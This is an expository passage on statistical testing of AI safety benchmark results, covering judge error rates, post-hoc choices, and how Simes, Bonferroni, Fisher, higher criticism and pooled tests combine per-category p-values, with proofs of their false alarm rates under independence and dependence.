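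Testing for "safe everywhere" reverses the roles of the two kinds of error. Misses can produce a false assurance of safety, while false positives only make it harder for a good model to pass. The judge in AILuminate errs on the side of false positives, so it is better suited to testing for "safe everywhere" than for "unsafe somewhere".

Judging the same responses repeatedly does not rule out errors, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), repeated verdicts were unanimous for 98.67% of the judged items, but the researchers note that this does not show that the judge agrees with people. Their software also counted a response as safe whenever the call to the judge failed, and did not record how often that happened.

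If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can invert the formula above to estimate the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, which dates from 1978. The corrected estimate can be negative when few responses are unsafe, so adjusting the limit is easier for a test. Feng and colleagues do this for the null that the model is at or above the limit, and the same adjustment works for the category null. With a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%, the evaluator tests the reported rate against 1.89% instead of 1%. The test then needs 16 unsafe labels instead of 10 to reject at level 0.05.

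The evaluator must estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled. With 100 safe responses and a false positive rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point, as large as the limit. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a normal approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures. Their main simulation sets the tolerated failure rate at 25%. Rarer harms require more accurate judges. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

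A more cautious method avoids the approximation by using an upper confidence limit for the false positive rate. The evaluator assumes that the judge catches every unsafe response and raises the limit used in the test accordingly. The p-value must then include the small probability that the confidence limit is wrong. Suppose people check 2,000 safe responses from a category and the judge labelled them all correctly. The 99.9% upper limit for the false positive rate is 0.35%, which raises the limit for the test from 1% to 1.34%. In case B, the p-value for 13 unsafe labels rises from 0.0019 to 0.020, well above the Bonferroni threshold, so the finding is no longer significant. The evaluator would also need to repeat the check in each category because error rates differ between them. In Hu and colleagues' data, violence produced the most false positives.

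Judges also disagree about what counts as unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* collected 13 models' responses to the prompts of five benchmarks and ran every response through each benchmark's scorer (the judge, its instructions and its threshold). A model's unsafe rate varied more across scorers, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, than across prompt sets, where it was 9.9. The researchers call this suggestive because the sample was small and the difference only just significant. In the most extreme case, one scorer labelled 97.4% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the other four labelled between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe.

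Even the wording of the judge's instructions can greatly change the measured harmful rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, and DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A limit of 1% therefore means little unless the evaluator also specifies the judge and its instructions.

### Choices made after seeing the data

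An evaluator who chooses the judge or the limit after seeing the results can make the p-value larger or smaller. For example, 11 unsafe responses out of 500 give a p-value of 0.013 against a limit of 1%, but 0.14 against a limit of 1.5%. Each p-value is valid if the evaluator set the limit in advance, but not if the count influenced the choice.

Choosing the category after seeing the counts is just as harmful. Suppose all 12 categories are exactly at the limit and independent, and the evaluator reports only the one with the most unsafe responses, as if it had been the only one tested. Its p-value will be 0.05 or less in 32% of evaluations. Merging or splitting categories after seeing the counts, or adding prompts until the p-value is small enough, can mislead in the same way.

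*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* suggests that developers specify the whole protocol in advance and report how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Feng and colleagues add that evaluators should choose the judge using separate data, or correct for having tried several.

### Why the test is more cautious than its level

Because unsafe responses come in whole numbers, the p-value can take only certain values. With 500 prompts and a 1% limit, nine unsafe responses give a p-value of 0.067 and ten give 0.031, so a test at level 0.05 has a false alarm rate of at most 3.1%. If all 12 categories are independent and exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 32% rather than 46%. The Bonferroni threshold falls between the p-values for 12 and 13 unsafe responses, so under the same conditions the evaluator wrongly rejects the global null in 2.3%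 of evaluations, less than half the intended 5%. This reduces power, since a category with 12 unsafe responses narrowly misses the threshold.

Unsafe rates well below the limit make the test even more conservative. A category with a true rate of 0.2% gives one unsafe response per 500 on average, and its p-value is 0.96 or higher in 92% of evaluations. Such a category will almost never cause a false alarm, but it still counts as one of the 12 categories, so it makes the threshold stricter for a category that is over the limit.

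In ordinary use, most categories probably have harm rates far below the limit. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations, and a GPT-5 judge graded the replies in 19 categories. A sample of that size can detect rates as low as 0.001%, and the rates they found spanned four orders of magnitude. With a limit of 1%, the categories with the lowest rates would have p-values of almost 1.

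Testing against a lower limit requires a much larger sample. With 500 prompts and a limit of 0.01%, one unsafe response gives a p-value of 0.049 and two give 0.0012, so two are needed to meet the Bonferroni threshold. A category with a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, ten times the limit, would produce two or more in only 9% of evaluations. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate, because a false positive rate of 0.1% would add about 100 unsafe labels in 100,000 conversations.

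Statisticians can close the gaps between p-values with a randomised test, which uses a random number to decide borderline counts. For a model at the limit, the test's false alarm rate exactly equals its level. However, two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, which a developer or regulator would find hard to accept. Using more prompts is better. With 1,000 prompts per category, the Bonferroni cutoff is 20 unsafe responses, and the overall false alarm rate for 12 independent categories at the limit rises from 2.3% to 3.9%, much closer to the intended 5%.

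## Combining the category results into one test

Each of the twelve categories now has a valid p-value, but the evaluator wants a single test of the global null, the claim that no category's unsafe rate exceeds 1%. The Bonferroni correction provides one, but it uses only the smallest p-value. In case A, four categories each gave 11 unsafe responses out of 500, and Bonferroni gives the same result as if only one had. The Simes test, which John Simes published in 1986 as an improvement on Bonferroni, also accounts for how many p-values are small.

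### The Simes procedure

With *m* categories, the evaluator carries out the test in four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the *k*-th smallest by *m*/*k*, so that the smallest is multiplied by *m*, the second smallest by *m*/2, and the largest by 1.
3. Take the minimum of these products, which is the Simes p-value.
4. Reject the global null if the Simes p-value is at or below the chosen level.

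The first five products in case A are:

| *k* | *k*-th smallest p-value | *m*/*k* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0132 | 12 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 6 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.0132 | 4 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.0132 | 3 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.34 |

The remaining products are all above 0.95, so the Simes p-value is 0.040 and the evaluator rejects the global null at level 0.05. The product in the first row, 0.159, is the Bonferroni p-value. The Simes p-value is the smallest product in any row, so it is never larger than the Bonferroni p-value. In case B, where the model gave 13 unsafe responses in one category, the smallest product is in the first row, and both tests give 12 × 0.0019 = 0.023.

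For 12 categories with 500 prompts each, the Simes test rejects at level 0.05 if at least one category has 13 or more unsafe responses, at least two have 12 or more, at least four have 11 or more, or at least eight have 10 or more. Case A barely qualifies, since 10 unsafe responses instead of 11 in any one of the four categories would raise the p-value to 0.053.

### Why the false alarm rate is correct

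The proof is short for two independent p-values that are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At level *a*, the Simes test rejects if the smaller p-value is at most *a*/2 or the larger is at most *a*. This can happen in two ways that do not overlap. Both p-values may be at most *a*, which has probability *a*². Otherwise, one must be at most *a*/2 while the other is above *a*. Either p-value can be the small one, so this has probability 2 × (*a*/2) × (1 − *a*). The total is

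*a*² + *a*(1 − *a*) = *a*.

At level 0.05, the two parts are 0.0025 and 0.0475, so Simes rejects with probability 0.05. Bonferroni would reject with probability 0.0494, slightly less than the level allows.

The argument for more categories relies on a link between the Simes test and the best-known method for controlling the false discovery rate, which *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × *a*/*m*, and rejects the category nulls with the *k* smallest p-values. If no such *k* exists, it rejects nothing. The Simes test rejects the global null when such a *k* exists, which is exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects at least one category null. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2016) describes the Simes p-value as the lowest level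 at which the procedure would reject anything. At level 0.05, the procedure rejects four category nulls in case A and one in case B, but its guarantee covers the expected share of wrong rejections, not each individual rejection.

Let *R* be the number of category nulls that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects. Each category whose null is rejected gets a share of 1/*R*, and every other category gets a share of zero. The shares add up to 1 if the Simes test rejects and to 0 if it doesn't, so the test's false alarm rate is the sum of the categories' expected shares under the global null.

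With the other p-values held fixed, let *R*\* be the number of rejections there would be if one category's p-value were zero. If the procedure rejects that category, *R* equals *R*\*, because lowering a p-value that is already below the cutoff doesn't change the number of rejections. The procedure therefore rejects the category exactly when its p-value is at most *R*\* × *a*/*m*. This has probability *R*\* × *a*/*m*, and the category's share of the rejections is then 1/*R*\*, so its expected share is *a*/*m* whatever the value of *R*\*. Summing over the *m* categories gives *a*.

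Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2017) use this leave-one-out idea to prove related results in *A Unified Treatment of Multiple Testing with Prior Knowledge Using the p-filter*. The version above needs independence so that *R*\* carries no information about the category's own p-value. The guarantee also holds under some kinds of dependence, but not all.

With p-values based on counts, the false alarm rate is at most *a* rather than exactly *a*. For 12 independent categories exactly at the limit, the Simes test at level 0.05 rejects in 2.33% of evaluations, compared with 2.26% for Bonferroni.

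### Other ways to combine the results

Hemerik describes a slight refinement of Bonferroni named after Zbyněk Šidák. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*m*), which is 0.00427 for 12 categories, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00417. This cutoff is exact for independent p-values, but the false positive rate can exceed *a* when they are negatively dependent. Like Bonferroni, the test is best at detecting a single category far above the limit.

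Fisher's combination test uses every p-value. The evaluator adds up their logarithms:

*T* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ).

If the p-values are independent and uniform, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom, which has mean 2*m*. With 12 categories, the mean is 24 and the test rejects at level 0.05 when *T* is at least 36.4. Fisher's test is good at detecting moderate excesses in several categories, because each adds to the total. Hemerik warns that the test tends to give too many false alarms when the p-values are positively dependent.

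Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a score on the standard normal scale, adds the scores and divides by √*m*. A p-value of 0.0132 has a score of 2.22, one of 0.5 has a score of zero, and one of 0.96 has a score of −1.75. Categories below the limit therefore offset evidence from categories above it, so the method works best when nearly all categories are slightly above it. With exact binomial p-values, a category with no unsafe responses has a p-value of 1 and a score of minus infinity, so one such category makes rejection impossible.

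Higher criticism asks whether there are too many small p-values. The statistician John Tukey suggested the idea in 1976, and David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed it in 2004. For each of the *m*/2 smallest p-values, the evaluator calculates

√*m* × (*k*/*m* − *p*₍ₖ₎) / √(*p*₍ₖ₎(1 − *p*₍ₖ₎)),

where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest p-value, and takes the largest result. This is the difference between the observed and expected shares of p-values at or below *p*₍ₖ₎, measured in standard deviations. In case A, a third of the p-values are at or below 0.0132, where about 1.3% would be expected, and the statistic is 9.7. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015), which applies the method to counts of rare events, describes it as in some sense intermediate between Fisher's and Bonferroni's methods.

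The cutoff for higher criticism is about 4.65 for 12 independent p-values at level 0.05, much higher than for an ordinary test of one average. Lin (2025), in *STATS 300C*, notes on lectures by the statistician Emmanuel Candès, explains that the number of very small p-values has a much heavier-tailed distribution than the normal, so the statistic often reaches its maximum at the smallest p-values. With 12 categories, the smallest p-value alone causes more than 80% of the false alarms.

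A pooled test compares the total number of unsafe responses across all categories with the limit. With 6,000 prompts, a model exactly at 1% gives 60 unsafe responses on average, and the test rejects at 74 or more. If every category is within the limit, the average rate is too, so rejecting the hypothesis that the average is within the limit also rejects the global null. The pooled test is best at detecting a small excess spread across all categories. If only one category gives any unsafe responses, the test rejects only when that category gives at least 74 out of 500, or about 15%.

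### Many slightly unsafe categories or one very unsafe one

The six tests give very different p-values for the two cases. All except Bonferroni's are calculated for independent categories.

| Test | Case A: four categories with 11 | Case B: one category with 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Simes | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Bonferroni | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Fisher | 0.028 | 0.76 |
| Stouffer | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Higher criticism | 0.011 | 0.025 |
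| Pooled | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Fisher's test gives one of the strongest results in case A but no evidence in case B. In case A, the four elevated categories contribute 34.6 of the total *T* of 38.8. In case B, the one elevated category contributes 12.5 and the other eleven contribute 6.3 in total, so *T* is 18.8, which is below its average of 24 for independent, uniform p-values. The elevated category would need 20 unsafe responses for Fisher's test to reject, compared with 13 for Simes and Bonferroni.

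The pooled test falls just short of significance in case A because the other eight categories offset half of the excess. The four elevated categories gave 24 more unsafe responses than expected at the limit, but the other eight gave 12 fewer. If each of the twelve categories had given seven unsafe responses, the ranking of the tests would be reversed, with p-values of 0.002 for the pooled test, 0.007 for Stouffer, 0.08 for Fisher and 0.24 for Simes.

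Larger simulations show the same pattern. Lin compares Bonferroni with a chi-squared test, which behaves much like Fisher's, on a million hypotheses. With four very strong effects, Bonferroni detects a departure from the global null about 94% of the time and the chi-squared test about 6%. With 2,400 weak effects, Bonferroni's power is about 6% and the chi-squared test's about 66%. In Zhang's (2026) simulations in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, Fisher's test had 94% power with only 30 moderate effects, compared with 61% for Bonferroni.

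An evaluation with about a dozen categories is closer to a simulation by Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer (2017), in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis*. They ran ten independent tests and varied the number of false nulls from one to ten, making each effect weaker as the number grew so that the overall strength of the evidence stayed about the same. With 100 observations per test, the lowest power of each method across these settings was:

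| Method | Lowest power |
|---|---|
| Omnibus test | 63% |
| Higher criticism | 53% |
| Fisher | 49% |
| Simes | 44% |
| Bonferroni | 41% |
| Stouffer | 24% |

The omnibus test is their own proposal. The version in the table adds up the negative logarithms of the p-values one at a time, starting with the smallest p-value, and uses whichever partial sum is most unusual. They find the test's cutoff by simulation, which accounts for having looked at every partial sum.

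These figures overstate how well Fisher's test would do in most safety evaluations, because every true null in that simulation sits exactly on the boundary, while most harm categories are probably far below their limit. When Futschik and colleagues moved the true nulls well inside the permitted range, Fisher's test lost much of its power when few nulls were false. With one false null out of ten, the gap in power between it and the omnibus test exceeded 70 percentage points in some settings. The power of Bonferroni and higher criticism changed very little. Likewise, if the eight other categories in case A had given no unsafe responses, Fisher's p-value would rise from 0.028 to 0.075, while the Simes p-value would stay at 0.040.

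Simes has a modest advantage over Bonferroni. Suppose four categories have a true unsafe rate of 2%, the other eight have a rate of zero, and the categories are independent. Bonferroni detects the problem in 60% of evaluations and Simes in 63%. Case A was built to show a difference between the tests, but most data sets from such a model would not show one. When the p-values are independent and uniform, the Simes test has a false alarm rate of 5%. Cases where the smallest p-value is low enough to reject on its own account for 4.89 percentage points of that rate, and combinations of moderate results add only 0.11.

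Higher criticism spreads its error budget more evenly than Simes, so it gives a smaller p-value in case A and only a slightly larger one in case B. *FACT* (2018) proposes higher criticism for large sets of hypotheses and Bonferroni or Simes for small ones. For a dozen harm categories, Simes seems the better default because it needs no simulated cutoff, can be checked with a calculator, and remains valid under common forms of positive dependence. An evaluator who expects moderate failures in several categories, and has good reason to think the categories are independent, could reasonably prefer higher criticism. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021), on recognising inputs unlike a neural network's training data, likewise recommends Simes for a few strong signals and Fisher for many.

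The evaluator must choose the test before seeing the counts. Running both Simes and Fisher at level 0.05 and reporting the smaller p-value could raise the false alarm rate to nearly 10%. Running each at 0.025 keeps the total rate at or below 5%, but makes each test less likely to detect an unsafe model. At that level, the evaluator would still reject in Case B, where the Simes p-value is 0.023, but not in Case A, where the Fisher p-value is 0.028.

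### How the list of categories affects the verdict

Suppose the evaluator in case A adds eight categories in which the model gives no unsafe responses. The model's behaviour in the original categories is unchanged, but *m* rises from 12 to 20, so the fourth smallest p-value is multiplied by 20/4 instead of 12/4. The Simes p-value rises to 0.066, and the finding is no longer significant. Adding three such categories would have kept the Simes p-value just below 0.05, but adding four would have raised it above 0.05. Case B is less sensitive to added categories because its one p-value is much smaller, and its result stays significant with up to 26 categories.

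Other tests respond differently to the eight additions to case A. Fisher's p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.52, and the pooled p-value is then above 0.99. Higher criticism still rejects, with a p-value of about 0.02.

Splitting a category can weaken the test more than adding clean categories, because it also divides the evidence. Suppose case B's elevated category were split into two categories of 250 prompts, one with seven unsafe responses and the other with six. Their p-values would be 0.014 and 0.041, and the Simes p-value for the 13 categories would be 0.18 instead of 0.023. Merging has the opposite effect. If the four elevated categories in case A were merged, the combined category would have 44 unsafe responses out of 2,000 and a p-value of about two in a million.

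A developer that writes its own taxonomy could therefore make a rejection less likely by using many narrow categories, even if it fixed them before testing. Adding categories can also be justified, since an evaluation can't detect a harm it doesn't test for. Using a taxonomy from an outside body, such as the twelve categories in AILuminate, at least takes the choice away from the developer.

Testing in two stages limits the effect of padding. The evaluator groups related categories, calculates a Simes p-value for each group, and then applies the Simes test to the group p-values. Ramdas and colleagues prove that this keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level when the p-values are independent or have a common form of positive dependence.

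AILuminate's three kinds of harm (physical, other and context-dependent) could serve as the groups. If the four elevated categories in case A are all among the five physical harms, the p-value for that group is 0.0132 × 5/4, or 0.0166. Multiplying by three groups gives 0.0497, so the test still rejects, but less clearly than the ordinary Simes test, which gives 0.040. Adding eight clean categories to the context-dependent group would leave the result at 0.0497, while the ordinary Simes p-value would rise to 0.066. If the eight were added to the physical group instead, the test would no longer reject. The evaluator must fix the groups in advance, and a developer could still raise the p-value by adding whole groups.

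### Giving severe categories more weight

The ordinary Simes test treats all categories alike, but an evaluator may be much more worried about missing an excess in weapons than in defamation. Yosef Hochberg and Uri Liberman introduced a weighted version in 1994 that allows for such differences. The evaluator gives each category a weight, with the weights adding up to *m*, then divides each p-value by its category's weight and applies the Simes test to the results.

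For example, the evaluator could give indiscriminate weapons and the sexual exploitation of children a weight of 3 each, and the other ten categories a weight of 0.6 each. The weights add up to 12. Suppose the weapons category then has 12 unsafe responses, with a p-value of 0.0052, and no other category has more than five. The two versions of the test give:

- unweighted: 12 × 0.0052 = 0.062
- weighted: 12 × 0.0052/3 = 0.021

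The result narrowly misses significance without the weights but is a rejection with them. If the 12 unsafe responses had been in defamation instead, the weighted p-value would have been 12 × 0.0052/0.6 = 0.10, further from significance than without weights. If all four elevated categories in Case A had the lower weight, its p-value would rise from 0.040 to 0.066 and would no longer be significant.

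Ramdas and colleagues show that, for independent and uniform p-values, the weighted test's false alarm rate exactly equals its level as long as no weight exceeds 1 divided by that level. At level 0.05, the limit is 20, so this condition always holds with 12 categories. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, note that weights can also come from independent experiments. An evaluator could use an earlier round of testing to give more weight to the categories where the model seemed weakest, provided the new prompts and responses are independent of the old ones.

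Choosing the weights after seeing the new counts would invalidate the guarantee. An evaluator could then give a weight of 12 to the category with the most unsafe responses and zero to the rest, which is the same as reporting the worst category as if it had been the only one tested.

Weights change how much evidence the test requires in a category, but not the unsafe rate that the evaluator tolerates there. Even with a weight of 3, the null for weapons is that the unsafe rate is at most 1%. An evaluator who considers 1% too high for weapons should set a lower limit for that category and collect enough prompts to test it. The Simes test can combine p-values based on different limits, because each p-value need only be valid for its own null.

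## Which forms of dependence keep or break the Simes guarantee

The proof that the Simes test has the right false alarm rate assumed independent p-values. The p-values for different harm categories are unlikely to be independent, since the same judge often scores all the categories and one weakness in a model can affect several. The Bonferroni correction keeps its guarantee under any dependence. An evaluator who prefers the Simes test needs to know which forms of dependence preserve its guarantee, and how far the false alarm rate can rise under the others.

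The Simes guarantee is that a test at level *a* rejects a true global null with probability at most *a*. This is proven for independent p-values and for a broad kind of positive dependence. Under negative dependence, the probability can exceed *a*, but only slightly. With 12 categories, a contrived pattern of dependence can raise it from 5% to 15.5%.

### How dependence changes the error with two categories

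Suppose there are two categories and each p-value is uniform. The Simes test rejects if either p-value is at most *a*/2 or both are at most *a*. Each is at most *a*/2 with probability *a*/2, so the probability that at least one is equals *a* minus the probability that both are. The test also rejects when both lie between *a*/2 and *a*. Its false alarm rate is therefore

*a* + P(both between *a*/2 and *a*) − P(both at most *a*/2).

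Dependence affects the error only through the last two terms. The error falls when two very small p-values occur together, because they cause one rejection instead of two. When two moderately small p-values occur together, the error rises, because neither would have caused a rejection alone.

One-sided Gaussian tests give a simple illustration. In such a test, each category has a score that follows a standard normal distribution when the model is exactly at the limit, and the p-value is the probability of a higher score. At level 0.05, the false alarm rate depends on the correlation between the two scores as follows:

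| Correlation | Both p-values at most 0.025 | Both between 0.025 and 0.05 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 5.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.46% | 0.21% | 4.75% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 5.00% |
| −0.2 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00% |

The two terms cancel under independence and also when the p-values are identical. With identical p-values, the false alarm rate equals the level exactly for any number of categories. If all *m* p-values equal *p*, the products in the Simes procedure are *mp*/*k*, and the smallest is *p* itself. With 12 identical p-values, the Simes test therefore has a false alarm rate of 5%, while Bonferroni multiplies *p* by 12 and rejects in only 0.42% of evaluations. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the rate also equals the level when the tests form independent groups and the p-values within each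 group are identical.

### Positive regression dependence

When Simes proposed his test, he proved that it is exact under independence, checked a few positively dependent distributions numerically, and conjectured that positive dependence in general would keep the false alarm rate at or below the level. Sarkar (2008), in *On the Simes inequality and its generalization*, recounts that this was proved in stages, first for pairs of tests, then for scores that are independent given some shared quantity, and in 1998 for a larger class of distributions that Sarkar had studied. In 2001, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate under a still weaker condition, positive regression dependence. The Simes guarantee follows, because the false discovery rate equals the false alarm rate when the global null is true.

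The definition uses increasing events. An event is increasing if raising any of the p-values can never stop it from being true. One example is the event that at least ten of the twelve p-values are above 0.3. Under the global null, the p-values have positive regression dependence if

P(*D* | *p*ᵢ = *u*) never falls as *u* rises,

for every category *i* and every increasing event *D*. In other words, a larger p-value in one category never makes it less likely that the p-values as a whole are large.

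One-sided Gaussian tests satisfy this condition when no two scores are negatively correlated. If two scores have correlation ρ and the first equals *x*, the second has mean ρ*x* and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). The standard deviation doesn't depend on *x*, so a higher first score only shifts the distribution of the second. With a correlation of 0.5, the second p-value is at most 0.05 with probability 29% if the first is 0.01, but only 2.9% if the first is 0.5. With a correlation of −0.5, that probability is 0.06% if the first is 0.01 and 2.9% if the first is 0.5, which violates the condition. Similarly, with 12 categories and no negative correlations, a higher score in one category raises the means of the others or leaves them unchanged, and doesn't affect how they vary around those means.

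These calculations place the model exactly at the limit. Lower unsafe rates only raise the p-values, so the guarantee still holds for them.

The guarantee also holds for tests that divide all the scores by the same estimate of their standard deviation, as some *t*-tests do. Sarkar's 1998 paper claimed this, but Henry Block found a flaw in the proof. Sarkar's later paper proves the result directly for one-sided tests with non-negative correlations, at any significance level up to one half.

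Like the proof for independent p-values, the general proof splits the false alarm rate into the categories' expected shares of the *R* rejections that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure makes, and shows that each expected share is at most *a*/*m*. For a category with p-value *p*, the expected share is the sum over *r* = 1, …, *m* of

(1/*r*) × P(*p* ≤ *ra*/*m* and *R* = *r*).

A valid p-value is at most *ra*/*m* with probability at most *ra*/*m*, so each term is at most *a*/*m* times the conditional probability that *R* = *r*. That conditional probability is a difference:

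P(*R* ≤ *r* | *p* ≤ *ra*/*m*) − P(*R* ≤ *r* − 1 | *p* ≤ *ra*/*m*).

Raising p-values can only reduce the number of rejections, so "*R* ≤ *r* − 1" is an increasing event. Under positive regression dependence, tightening the condition from *p* ≤ *ra*/*m* to *p* ≤ (*r* − 1)*a*/*m* cannot make this event more likely. Tightening the condition in the subtracted term therefore gives an upper bound on the difference. When we add these bounds, each subtracted term cancels the first term for the previous value of *r*, leaving only P(*R* ≤ *m* | *p* ≤ *a*), which is 1. The expected share is thus at most *a*/*m*, and the *m* shares add up to at most *a*.

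This proof does not use normal distributions, so it also applies to p-values from counts of unsafe responses. The evaluator still needs a reason to believe the condition holds, because it concerns every increasing event and no realistic number of evaluations could verify it directly.

### Negative dependence

Under negative dependence, small p-values in several categories occur together no more often than under independence. Counts with a fixed total are a common example, because a higher count in one category leaves less for the others. Negative dependence reduces the overlap between false alarms, so the Simes test can reject more often than its level allows. Chi and colleagues proved that the excess is small.

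They use a weak definition of negative dependence, which requires only that, for any *k* categories and any cutoff *u*, all *k* p-values are at most *u* with probability at most *u*^*k*. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The Simes test rejects only if, for some *k*, at least *k* categories have p-values at or below *ka*/*m*.
2. For any particular set of *k* categories, this has probability at most (*ka*/*m*)^*k*.
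3. There are C(*m*, *k*) such sets, and adding up their probabilities gives an upper bound, as in the Bonferroni correction.

The case *k* = 1 contributes *m* × *a*/*m* = *a*, so the false alarm rate is at most

*a* + Σ C(*m*, *k*) · (*ka*/*m*)^*k*, summed over *k* = 2, …, *m*.

However many categories there are, the term for *k* = 2 is at most 2*a*² and the term for *k* = 3 is at most 4.5*a*³. The remaining terms shrink quickly. For levels up to 0.1, the total is at most

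*a* + 2*a*² + 6*a*³.

At level 0.05, the sum is at most 0.0556 for any number of categories and 0.0551 for 12. Running the test at level 0.0454 keeps the error at or below 0.05 under this kind of dependence.

With two categories, the sum allows an error of 0.0525, and some negatively dependent p-values reach it. These p-values are never both below 0.025, and they both fall between 0.025 and 0.05 with probability 0.0025, the most that the definition permits. Gaussian tests exceed the 0.05 level by much less. In Chi and colleagues' example with two negatively correlated Gaussian tests, the actual error is about 0.0501. The error is highest at a correlation of about −0.2 and falls back to 0.05 as the correlation approaches −1, where the two p-values can no longer both be small.

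*On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) tightens the bound for Gaussian tests with no positive correlations. Its proof uses the smallest *k* for which at least *k* p-values are at or below *ka*/*m*. If *k* is 2 or more, at most *k* − 2 p-values are at or below the previous cutoff, (*k* − 1)*a*/*m*, because otherwise a smaller *k* would have worked. At least two p-values therefore lie between the two cutoffs. For Gaussian tests with no positive correlations, this is no more likely than under independence, but the weak definition does not imply that. The resulting bound at level 0.05 is 0.05147 for any number of tests.

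All these bounds assume p-values that can take any value between 0 and 1. With 500 prompts per category, counts of unsafe responses leave more room. Applying the same three steps to the cutoffs for 12 categories (13 unsafe responses in one, 12 in two, 11 in four or 10 in eight) gives a false alarm rate of at most

12 × 0.0019 + 66 × 0.0052² + 495 × 0.0132⁴ + 495 × 0.0311⁸ ≈ 0.025.

Negative dependence therefore can't raise the error above 2.5% in this evaluation. With 1,000 prompts per category, the bound is still below 4.5%. An evaluator with data like these doesn't need to lower the level to 0.0454 to keep the error below 5%.

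### The worst possible dependence

Without any assumption about dependence, the formula for two categories shows how bad the error can get. The error is highest when the two p-values are never both at most *a*/2 but are always between *a*/2 and *a* together. At level 0.05, the following arrangement achieves this:

| First p-value | Second p-value | Probability | Simes test |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.025 | above 0.05 | 2.5% | rejects |
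| above 0.05 | at most 0.025 | 2.5% | rejects |
| between 0.025 and 0.05 | between 0.025 and 0.05 | 2.5% | rejects |
| above 0.05 | above 0.05 | 92.5% | does not reject |

If the values are spread evenly within each range, each p-value is uniform on its own and therefore valid. The test still rejects in 7.5% of evaluations. A very small p-value in one category never occurs with a small one in the other, so the rejections from very small p-values in the two categories never overlap. Moderately small p-values always occur together, so each pair of them produces a rejection.

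The Simes test can exceed its nominal error rate even when the p-values have a strong positive correlation overall. If the two p-values are equal whenever they fall in the same range, their correlation is about 0.90, but the error is still 7.5%. Outside the Gaussian setting, a strong positive correlation therefore does not ensure the Simes guarantee as positive regression dependence does, because the error depends on the few evaluations in which the p-values are small.

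Gerhard Hommel showed in 1983 that, for *m* tests, the largest possible error is

*a* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*),

or 1 if this is larger. The shares of the rejections explain why the error can't be higher. If a category's p-value lies between (*r* − 1)*a*/*m* and *ra*/*m*, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can reject that category only along with at least *r* − 1 others, so its share is at most 1/*r*. A uniform p-value lies in that interval with probability *a*/*m*. The expected share is therefore at most *a*/*m* times the sum in brackets, and adding the *m* shares gives Hommel's formula.

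The worst case for 12 categories extends the arrangement for two. In 5% of evaluations, exactly one category has a p-value of at most 0.0042, a twelfth of the level. In another 2.5%, exactly two categories have p-values between 0.0042 and 0.0083. In another 1.67%, exactly three have p-values between 0.0083 and 0.0125. The pattern continues until the last 0.42%, in which all twelve p-values lie between 0.0458 and 0.05. All other p-values are above 0.05. Each group is just large enough to cause a rejection, so the test rejects in about 15.5% of evaluations in total.

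Whole-number counts lower this maximum too. With 500 prompts in each of 12 categories, all exactly at the limit, the worst possible dependence gives an error rate of 9.4%. Under that dependence, categories would reach 13 unsafe responses alone, 12 in pairs, 11 in groups of four and 10 in groups of eight.

It is hard to see why a real model would behave this way, because the sizes of the groups would have to match the test's cutoffs, which have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Hemerik also notes how difficult it is to find dependence that breaks the Simes test. Hommel's factor grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of tests, *m*, and *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control* (2017) calls it exaggeratedly conservative. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction multiplies the p-values by the same factor to control the false discovery rate under any dependence, as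 *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains.

### Mixed correlations in one-sided tests

Scores for some harm categories may rise together while others move in opposite directions. A single negatively correlated pair of one-sided Gaussian scores violates positive regression dependence, and if another pair is positively correlated, the bounds for negative dependence don't apply either.

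The error can exceed the level here as well. If two Gaussian tests have a correlation of −0.2 and each p-value is included six times, the resulting 12 tests have perfect positive correlation within each group of six and negative correlation between the groups. The Simes test then rejects if either original p-value is at most *a*/2 or both are at most *a*. This is the same condition as with two tests, so the error at level 0.05 is again 0.0501.

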